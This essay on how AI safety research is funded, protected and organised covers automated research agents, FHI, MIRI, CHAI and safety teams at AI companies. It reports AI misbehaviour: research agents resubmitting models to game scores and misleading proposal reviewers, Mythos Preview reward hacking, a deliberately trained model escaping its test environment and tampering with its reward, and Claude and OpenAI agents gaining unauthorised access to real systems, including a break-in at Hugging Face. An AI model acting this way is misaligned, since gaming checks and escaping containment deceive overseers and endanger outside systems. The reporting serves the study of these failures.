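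Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 in model fees for each question. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. The agents ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, so the difference in results is probably due more to the task than to the model.

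The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, which included repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors then graded the papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, but the agents had tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and given up on them too early. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were inadequate, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

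Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its whole budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model and plans to try newer ones. The result may soon be out of date, but it shows that an AI can do engineering quickly without having good judgement about research.

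For a question with a good benchmark, agents might save the professor in the example the time she spends on hiring and experiments, which is 8 of her 22 months. They would save the company 2 of its 5 months. Her project would then take 14 months and the company's 3, so hers would take about 4.7 times as long, up from 4.4. On an open-ended question, somebody still has to notice that an idea has failed and think of a better one, and neither organisation can yet rely on an agent for that.

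Even good benchmarks may not keep experiments fast. Chen and colleagues point out that some serious faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. An agent cannot try 150 solutions in two days if each test takes a week. They worry that progress on alignment could then fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Is faster safety research always better?

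A good argument for speed is that AI companies keep releasing more capable models, and a safety method helps less if it is finished after the model it was meant for is released. In 22 months, a company may well replace the model that the professor set out to study.

But faster research also produces errors faster. Suppose a group gets 10 results a year, one of them wrong, and has time to check all 10, so it catches the error. If agents raise its output to 100 results with the same error rate, and it can still check only 10, it will miss about 9 of the 10 wrong results and may rely on them in later work. Reading Chen and colleagues' 1,601 short papers for half an hour each would take one person 20 weeks of full-time work.

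Errors in automated research may also be harder to catch. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research is full of questions where human approval is a poor sign that an answer is right. They expect agents to make more undetected systematic errors on these questions than human researchers do. Someone who combined many such results could then wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe to release.

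Chen and colleagues' agents may share errors, since those working on the same fault mostly chose the same kind of method. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on better answers that it had written itself. If that approach has a hidden flaw, its variations could all share it, so their successes would not be independent evidence.

Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight attempts, agents tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported as its best. However, these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and the count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected.

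How far an error spreads depends partly on the organisation. A company can use a mistaken finding in its next model within weeks, before anyone outside has seen it. A professor's mistaken preprint spreads only if other people believe it, but they can keep repeating a public mistake after it has been corrected, as has happened with the figure of 620 safety researchers. Slow review offers only limited protection, because reviewers also miss errors.

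Speed is most valuable when results can be checked about as quickly as they are produced. Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmark, for example, tests a new method almost as quickly as an agent can produce one. When nobody knows how to measure a fault, a group can produce results faster but cannot rely on them any sooner.

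## Freedom to pursue basic questions in universities and independent institutes

Researchers pursue basic questions in machine ethics and AI safety for understanding, and no product, grant deliverable or current model depends on the answers. Two examples are whether a computer can calculate what is right and how a machine should reason about a world that includes the machine itself. Such questions have no benchmark or deadline. Many people think universities are the natural place to study them, because a university has no AI model to sell and promises to protect its scholars from people who dislike their ideas.

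That promise covers only part of what a researcher needs. She needs permission, so that nobody can forbid the question or punish her for asking it, and she needs resources, such as a salary, time and colleagues. A retired engineer who thinks about robot ethics at home has permission, but he has to do everything alone. A young researcher on a generous grant for image recognition has a salary and colleagues, but she can't spend the grant on the question she would rather study.

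### What academic freedom and tenure protect

Academic freedom mostly concerns what academics are permitted to do. Many American universities follow a 1940 statement, agreed by the American Association of University Professors and an association of colleges, that entitles academics to full freedom in research and publication as long as they do their other duties adequately. Tenure makes this freedom enforceable, because a university that keeps an academic after a trial period of up to seven years may then dismiss her only for a serious reason, such as misconduct or a financial emergency. Britain's Education Reform Act 1988 ended this kind of job security for new appointments, but it also aimed to let academics question received wisdom without risking their jobs.

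Tenure also gives a professor a salary and whatever time teaching leaves her, but not assistants, students or computing power. It does not cover researchers on short contracts, who do much of the work in many groups. If a university dislikes what such a researcher studies, it can let her contract run out instead of dismissing her, and she may never learn whether her topic was a factor.

Disciplines also restrict topics, even when each researcher is free to choose. A philosophy department usually hires people who publish in philosophy journals, where philosophers review the papers. A young researcher who wants a permanent post has a strong reason to pick questions that philosophers recognise as philosophy. Questions that fall between philosophy and computer science are risky in both departments, and a researcher interested in them may have spent ten years becoming an expert on something else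 by the time she has tenure.

A good argument for this arrangement is that specialists are better than outsiders at recognising bad work. A university that hired anyone with an ambitious question would soon employ many people whose work is unsound. But specialists judge best where there is an accepted method, and some basic questions don't have one yet.

### The Andersons and the computability of ethics

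Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, started working on machine ethics around 2000. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with two Greek philosophers, Michael recalls that most people then considered the idea science fiction. Nobody stopped the Andersons from pursuing it, but other people's disbelief narrowed their research. They limited themselves to immediate, practical problems in the hope of convincing the sceptics.

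MedEthEx, a medical ethics adviser, was built to show that ethics is computable, at least in a small domain. It dealt with one common dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, should the health worker try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal?

The program considered three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. Each duty got a score from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest possible satisfaction. The Andersons gave the program several cases where the right answer was clear, and it used inductive logic, which infers a general rule from examples, to find a principle that fitted them. Roughly, the principle was:

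challenge the refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and (avoiding harm < 0 or doing good = −2)

The last two scores are for accepting the refusal. Suppose a patient refuses an injection because he panics at the sight of needles, so his decision is not fully autonomous. If the injection would only have shortened a mild illness, accepting his refusal might score 0 on avoiding harm and −1 on doing good, and the health worker should accept it. If he is likely to lose a leg without the injection, the score on avoiding harm is negative and she should try again. If he refuses because of a settled religious belief, his decision is fully autonomous and she should accept it whatever the other scores are.

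Under this rule, even a slight violation of the duty to avoid harm can justify a challenge, but a failure to do good must be serious to justify one. Susan Anderson points out that this agrees with the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that the duty not to harm people is weightier than the duty to benefit them. But the program learned this rule from clear cases, and a hospital mostly needs advice on unclear ones. Somebody also has to decide how autonomous a panicking patient is before the program can do anything, and that may be the hardest part of the dilemma.

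The project needed little more than two academics with some time to think. University posts also let the Andersons keep using an approach that was going out of fashion. In 2021, Michael thought deep learning had little to offer machine ethics because it needs a lot of data and there was little data on ethics. AI companies have since trained chatbots on large numbers of human judgements, so the shortage of data looks like less of an obstacle than he expected. His other objection, that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a system that learns this way, has held up much better.

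### A donor's institute inside a university

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) took on the kind of speculative question that the Andersons avoided. Its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, wanted to study humanity's long-term prospects, including extinction, radical changes to human biology and machines more intelligent than people. Sandberg (2024), one of the first researchers Bostrom hired, recounts the institute's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that his account is not unbiased. He thinks the most surprising thing about FHI is that it ever started, since it began without the prestige, track record, clear target or home discipline that academic funders prefer.

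The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) started because of one donor, James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future. He gave Oxford University money for a new school of interdisciplinary research, and some of it paid for FHI. The first grant was for three years and, with extensions, came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. In the early years, this supported only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

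Those researchers could study almost anything but lacked the money to do so full-time. The European Union paid for FHI's first major project, on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. The researchers did this work and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about most. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have been work to satisfy grants. FHI later took £0.9 million from the reinsurance company Amlin to study whether insurers endanger the whole industry by relying on the same models of catastrophes. Sandberg considers this work useful but not a natural fit for FHI.

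Martin's money let Bostrom change direction. In 2009, he began a book about the risks to humanity's existence, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. FHI's members could choose their own questions, but many AI researchers doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. The members therefore had to present their answers in a form that computer scientists would respect, and they began publishing at AI conferences.

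*Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and money became much easier to get. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, with few restrictions. The second grant came from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI. The institute grew to about 40 staff, who did not have to teach and felt less and less pressure to publish in journals.

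This should have been ideal for basic research, but FHI left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent. According to Sandberg, the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and then stopped it altogether.

### The conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy

FHI's members blame the faculty's slowness and rigid rules. Sandberg reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. A donor offered money to pay for outside software engineers, but accepting it for that purpose through the university proved too difficult, and the expansion never happened.

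According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

The faculty has said much less. When FHI closed, Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* noted that the reasons for the freeze were not public. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers how best to structure its research and decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

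The best evidence for the faculty's side therefore comes from people who worked at FHI. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed many of them for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an article in *Asterisk*, which discloses funding from FHI's biggest donor. He found that FHI had a reputation for being difficult. Its staff used the wrong email program and travelled without risk assessments. Once they forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which was badly received.

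Each of these offences is petty. But Ough also reports that FHI had become larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. A small faculty office was responsible for the contracts, travel and spending of a fast-growing institute that disliked paperwork. Lack of capacity is a believable reason for imposing a hiring freeze, but a less convincing one for keeping it in place for years, since FHI had donors who might have paid for more administrators.

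Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. He also says that its members made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of the university because they misjudged how people would react, and that FHI kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. In his 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research before relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back by about a year.

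Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, adds a harsher judgement from Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI. She thinks a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and perhaps even hindered the understanding of global risks, and that Bostrom led autocratically and ignored signs of trouble. Staff saw such signs too, and in 2019 they listed the main dangers to FHI in a shared document, which nobody else seems to have read. Many of them suggested some version of trouble with the university's administration, and someone worried that too much of FHI's research ended up in private documents that nobody else read.

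In January 2023, the university suspended Bostrom over a 1996 email in which he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and quoted a racial slur. He had just published the email, with an apology, because he expected a critic to release it. In August, the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure.

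### Permission without a job

No public evidence shows that the faculty tried to forbid any of FHI's questions, but the faculty may have disliked the work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Within four months of the closure, though, Oxford announced a laboratory on AI and human flourishing in the same faculty, with entirely new staff. FHI's former members could still pursue their questions, but the university no longer paid them to do so together.

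FHI hired people for two or three years at a time because, according to Sandberg, it is practically impossible to fire anyone at Oxford. Short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who did not fit. Sandberg guesses that about 30% had their contracts extended. But short contracts also made the closure fairly easy. Protection against dismissal was of little use, because the faculty could end the institute without dismissing anyone.

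FHI was set up to combine disciplines, but it had to recruit through the philosophy faculty. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to make a senior appointment from another field, and very hard to hire anyone without a conventional academic career. He adds that this sometimes kept FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional institute also at Oxford, opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good. Its researchers published many papers in peer-reviewed journals, and Ough presented it as a comparable organisation that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, but it closed in 2025. It had also depended on donors for its running costs, for which Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling almost £2.4 million. Both institutes were inside a university but still needed to please a foundation.

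### MIRI's mathematical agenda

MIRI, which never had a faculty to deal with, concentrated from 2013 on what it called agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and act. Standard theories of rational choice treat the reasoner as standing outside the world and knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs, but a real computer is part of the world it reasons about and has limited time to calculate. MIRI's researchers feared that nobody could make a highly intelligent machine safe without a theory that accounted for both facts.

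Their best-known result is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. It concerns how to assign probabilities to facts that one could in principle work out, which ordinary probability theory doesn't explain. For example, a certain digit of pi, far beyond any that people have computed, either is or isn't a 7. A reasoner who knew every consequence of mathematics would therefore give "it is a 7" a probability of 1 or 0, but someone who has not done the calculation should say about 1 in 10.

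Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%. They called the prices reasonable if no trader with a practical method of calculation could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If shares in every possible value of distant digits of pi stayed at 30 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling one share in each of the ten values, collecting $3 per digit and paying out only $1. The researchers proved that an algorithm can set prices that prevent all such trading in the long run. The algorithm is far too slow to be useful, but it showed that a coherent answer exists.

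MIRI's researchers also worked on decision theory, including how a program should choose when another program can predict its choice by reading its code. This work had no customers, and little of it would have helped anyone's product. MIRI could support the research for years because its leaders thought it was important and its donors trusted them.

In 2017, MIRI turned to a new research programme that needed more engineering, and it kept most of the results private. By the end of 2020, its leaders considered the programme largely a failure. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan, then announced in early 2024 that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to stop progress towards AI that is smarter than people.

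MIRI gave several reasons. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected. Politicians and the public had taken the danger of extinction more seriously than it expected. It also thought the field, including its own work, had made little progress on alignment compared with what was necessary. In an internal poll in autumn 2023, most MIRI researchers expected AI to match human abilities in under ten years, with a median of nine. Researchers who expect this have little reason to work on a mathematical theory that needs fifteen years to mature.

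One member of MIRI disagreed publicly. They accepted a short-term push on policy but argued that MIRI was still better at research and should do more technical work on topics like safety standards. The agent foundations team left later in 2024.

MIRI's leaders made the change themselves, without being forced to by a funder or university, and their reasons make sense given what they believed. But they had always studied basic questions in order to prevent a catastrophe, so a new estimate of how much time was left was enough to end the institute's support for that work. A tenured professor could have disagreed with the same forecasts and carried on with her proofs, though she could also have wasted thirty years on a theory that was never going to work.

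### Are universities the natural home of basic questions?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is the strongest example for people who think so. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, started it in 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The grant was for five years, much longer than most of those described earlier. Russell also already had a permanent post, which he would have kept if the centre had failed.

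One of CHAI's early questions was whether an intelligent machine would let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues considered a robot that does not know how much a person values its next action. Call the value of the action u, and the value of being switched off 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person knows u and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth

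E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

where E means the average over what the robot thinks possible. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will prevent the bad outcome. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The reason disappears if the robot is certain of u, and it gets weaker if the person often makes mistakes.

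This question is almost as strange as many of FHI's, and in 2016 no company urgently needed the answer. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expressed it as a game with a mathematical solution. Papers of that kind are normal in computer science, so a student could work on the question without harming her chances of an academic job. FHI's members had no such standard format for studying humanity's long-term prospects, at least at first.

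CHAI and the Andersons support a limited version of the claim about universities. In both cases, professors chose a question they could work on with a few colleagues or students, using methods their own disciplines accepted. If their outside money had run out, they could have continued, but only on a smaller scale. Few other arrangements suit that kind of question as well as university employment.

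It worked much less well for FHI, which needed dozens of people from several disciplines, most of whom had no permanent posts. Oxford did give FHI respectability when hardly anyone took its subject seriously, and Sandberg thinks it did unexpectedly well for a three-year project. FHI also lasted nineteen years, longer than MIRI kept up its agent foundations work. But both of FHI's best periods for basic research depended on donors who gave money without choosing the topic. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topics is more valuable than a lot of funding.

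These are only four organisations, and all of them are famous. Academics who wanted to ask a strange question in 2005, but dropped it because they needed a job, left no institute to study. If there were many of them, universities support basic questions less well than one would conclude from CHAI.

A university could better protect an institute like FHI by giving it permanent posts of its own, outside any single faculty. In FHI's last years, its senior staff sought similar protection and considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university altogether. They were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford, and neither the college nor the physics plan went ahead.

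## Freedom and resources of safety researchers inside companies

A tenured professor can keep working on her topic when the money runs out, but she may have only a few AI chips. A safety researcher at an AI company usually has more resources but less security. Her employer can give her thousands of chips and access to a model that nobody outside the company has seen, but it can also take them away, close her team or fire her.

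People who recommend company jobs cite access to unreleased models, computing power, good colleagues and a short route from a finding to a product. If these matter, company researchers should be doing important experiments that outsiders could not do, and their results should change how the company trains, tests or releases its models. The case against company jobs is strong if managers cut safety research when it competes with products for chips, people or time, and the researchers can do nothing about it. Managers' power to reassign people is not enough to make that case, since every employer has it.

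### What insiders can do

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives good examples of work that needs inside access. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task properly) while it was still in training. Outside researchers would have seen at most the finished model. Mythos Preview wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and it added too many disclaimers in order to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught the model these habits, and resumed from an earlier version.

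By April, Anthropic was producing training environments (the tasks a model practises on) faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes to them for about a month and found faults in more than 10%. Researchers later deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model without the extra training misbehaved less, as did several released models. A university could invent its own faulty tasks, but it could not test how Anthropic's faulty tasks affect Anthropic's models.

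All of this is Anthropic's account of itself, though it includes failures. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during a misconfigured test. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The accident, rather than research, led the company to quickly add tests for such misalignment, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

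In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives later wrote to OpenAI that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this from the New York Times. If this account is accurate, it is close to a direct test of the critics' claim, because the employees had access and found a real weakness, but the executives put the schedule first.

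California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a similar accusation in a lawsuit filed in November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming the breach on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that every major AI company has identified the same problem (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has tested the allegations yet.

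Companies sometimes support basic research for years. Anthropic has studied interpretability since its first year, 2021, when its researchers were trying to work out what the parts of tiny models with no commercial use computed. In 2024 they found millions of concepts represented inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that customers were using, and by strengthening one of them they could make the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge constantly. Anthropic is now using interpretability to investigate whether its models detected that they were on the real internet during the incidents. This research has lasted five years, longer than most of the grants described earlier. But Chris Olah, who leads it, co-founded the company, and most researchers have nobody so powerful to defend their project.

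### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) and gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, at least at first. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

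Less than a year later, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. One of them said that nobody had explained how to calculate that figure (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1 to 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

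These readings lead to very different budgets. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 million chip-hours by July 2023, so that 20% was 20 million. If OpenAI spread this evenly over four years, the team would get 5 million a year, or a little over 4 million in the ten months it existed. If OpenAI saved most of it for the last year, the team might have received only 1 million in those ten months without OpenAI breaking its promise. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem, not to one team, and expected many other teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company could have counted.

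OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets, but Kahn's sources said executives routinely turned the team down. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share of computing power at 1 to 2%. It doesn't specify whether that is a share of what OpenAI had in 2023 or later, so the refused requests are better evidence of the shortage.

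Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on the board, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI closed the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left. One of them, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, later co-wrote the study of automated researchers described earlier, so some of the team's research programme continued at a competitor.

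Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theory about future models to testing models under development. That priority is defensible, and MIRI also gave up on a theory when its leaders changed their minds. But OpenAI closed the team ten months into a programme that it had said would last four years.

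### Reorganisations and what they change

Other companies had already broken up similar teams. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. Microsoft said it still had an Office of Responsible AI and people doing such work in its product teams. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most members to generative AI, to bring them closer to the products. In early 2024, Google broke up a team that checked new projects against its AI principles, and said the change would strengthen this work across the company.

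OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since Superalignment. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very advanced AI, left in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*), and OpenAI dispersed his team. In July 2026 the company put safety and research under one vice president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the latest in a long series of departures and closures.

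The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but the newspaper did not withdraw its report. According to a spokesperson cited in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two sides describe much the same arrangement, so they may mostly disagree about whether specialists who report to the same person count as a team.

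A common justification for these changes is that safety staff do more good when they work closely with the people building the product. This is reasonable, since a separate team may hear about a dangerous feature too late to change it. But a researcher in a product group reports to a manager who has a launch date to meet, which makes it harder for her to insist on a delay. Comparing staff numbers, computing budgets and the number of delayed releases before and after a reorganisation could show which effect is larger, but companies rarely publish any of these figures.

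Managers can also move people towards safety. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and transferred some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. It had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic disclosed the changes on 31 August 2026, but both Anthropic and Fortune (2026) say they began in April, before that summer's incidents. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

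The transfer shows that a company can quickly put safety before new products, which a university could hardly do. Alignment research may not have gained from it, however. Security work took priority over other work, including research where necessary, so some safety researchers may even have had to wait. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI promised to invest "significantly more" in its ability to intervene when models misbehave. This promise is even vaguer than the one from 2023, which included a number.

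### What protects a researcher who disagrees

Company researchers in the United States usually have no equivalent of tenure. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for almost any lawful reason. Researchers who leave may also lose a lot of money, because AI companies pay partly in shares.

Until 2024, OpenAI used these shares to discourage criticism. Departing employees had to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Kahn reported that those who refused, or who later criticised OpenAI in public, could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. They also could not mention that the clause existed. Altman said that he had not known about the equity provision, that he was embarrassed, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the clause. Even if OpenAI never carried out the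 threat, fear of losing their shares was part of the reason Kahn's sources asked for anonymity.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection mostly covers illegal acts, while many dangers of AI were not illegal. They wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and tolerate public disclosure if those channels failed. The four signers then working at OpenAI withheld their names.

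California has since met part of this demand. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a danger. It protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

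Under SB 53, if an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because employers seldom give criticism as the reason for firing someone. But a researcher who fears that her company's next design will be hard to monitor may not be able to point to a specific danger. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to an outside research group.

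That limit matters in the case of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the institute that investigated the Hugging Face breach. He and Balesni had also argued for preserving models' chain of thought, the written reasoning that lets people see what a model is planning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected a leak of its model designs.

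OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It also claimed to have found a breach of trust beyond what they had described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, but OpenAI's spokeswoman later said that the access itself was not a problem.

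Outsiders can't tell who is right, because a company might give the same short explanation whether it had caught a serious leak or wanted to get rid of critics. Korbak says that some colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is hardly neutral, but one would expect this fear when nobody knows which rule the three broke. In a letter reproduced in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, the three sensibly ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

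They addressed the letter to OpenAI's board and several safety bodies. The strongest of these is the Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of board members and can delay a model's release until the company deals with its concerns. The Safety Advisory Group consists of staff and makes recommendations to management. The committee's power over releases is important, but it does not give the committee a say in who keeps a job. The three also wrote to the committee after their dismissal, when it could at most ask management to reconsider.

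### When staff speak together

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers wanted the means to slow down if necessary but did not call for an immediate pause. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported a higher count the next day, and Wang later gave a total of 1,386, which she guessed was 8 to 10% of the leading companies' staff.

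The letter drew so many signatures partly because signing it was safe. The signers revealed no secrets, accused no employer and directed their request at the government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Altman said soon afterwards that the industry might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is good evidence that concern about the speed of AI development is widespread inside the companies, but it is weak evidence that employees can safely oppose their managers, because signers at Anthropic and OpenAI were agreeing with theirs.

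Signers at Meta were in a different position because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has opposed a slowdown. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had also taken a risk by urging limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that their employers were then negotiating to accept a military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The signers argued that the government was exploiting each company's fear that the others would give in, so employees needed to know where staff at the other companies stood. Signing in large numbers also protects employees, because a company can replace three researchers much more easily than several hundred.

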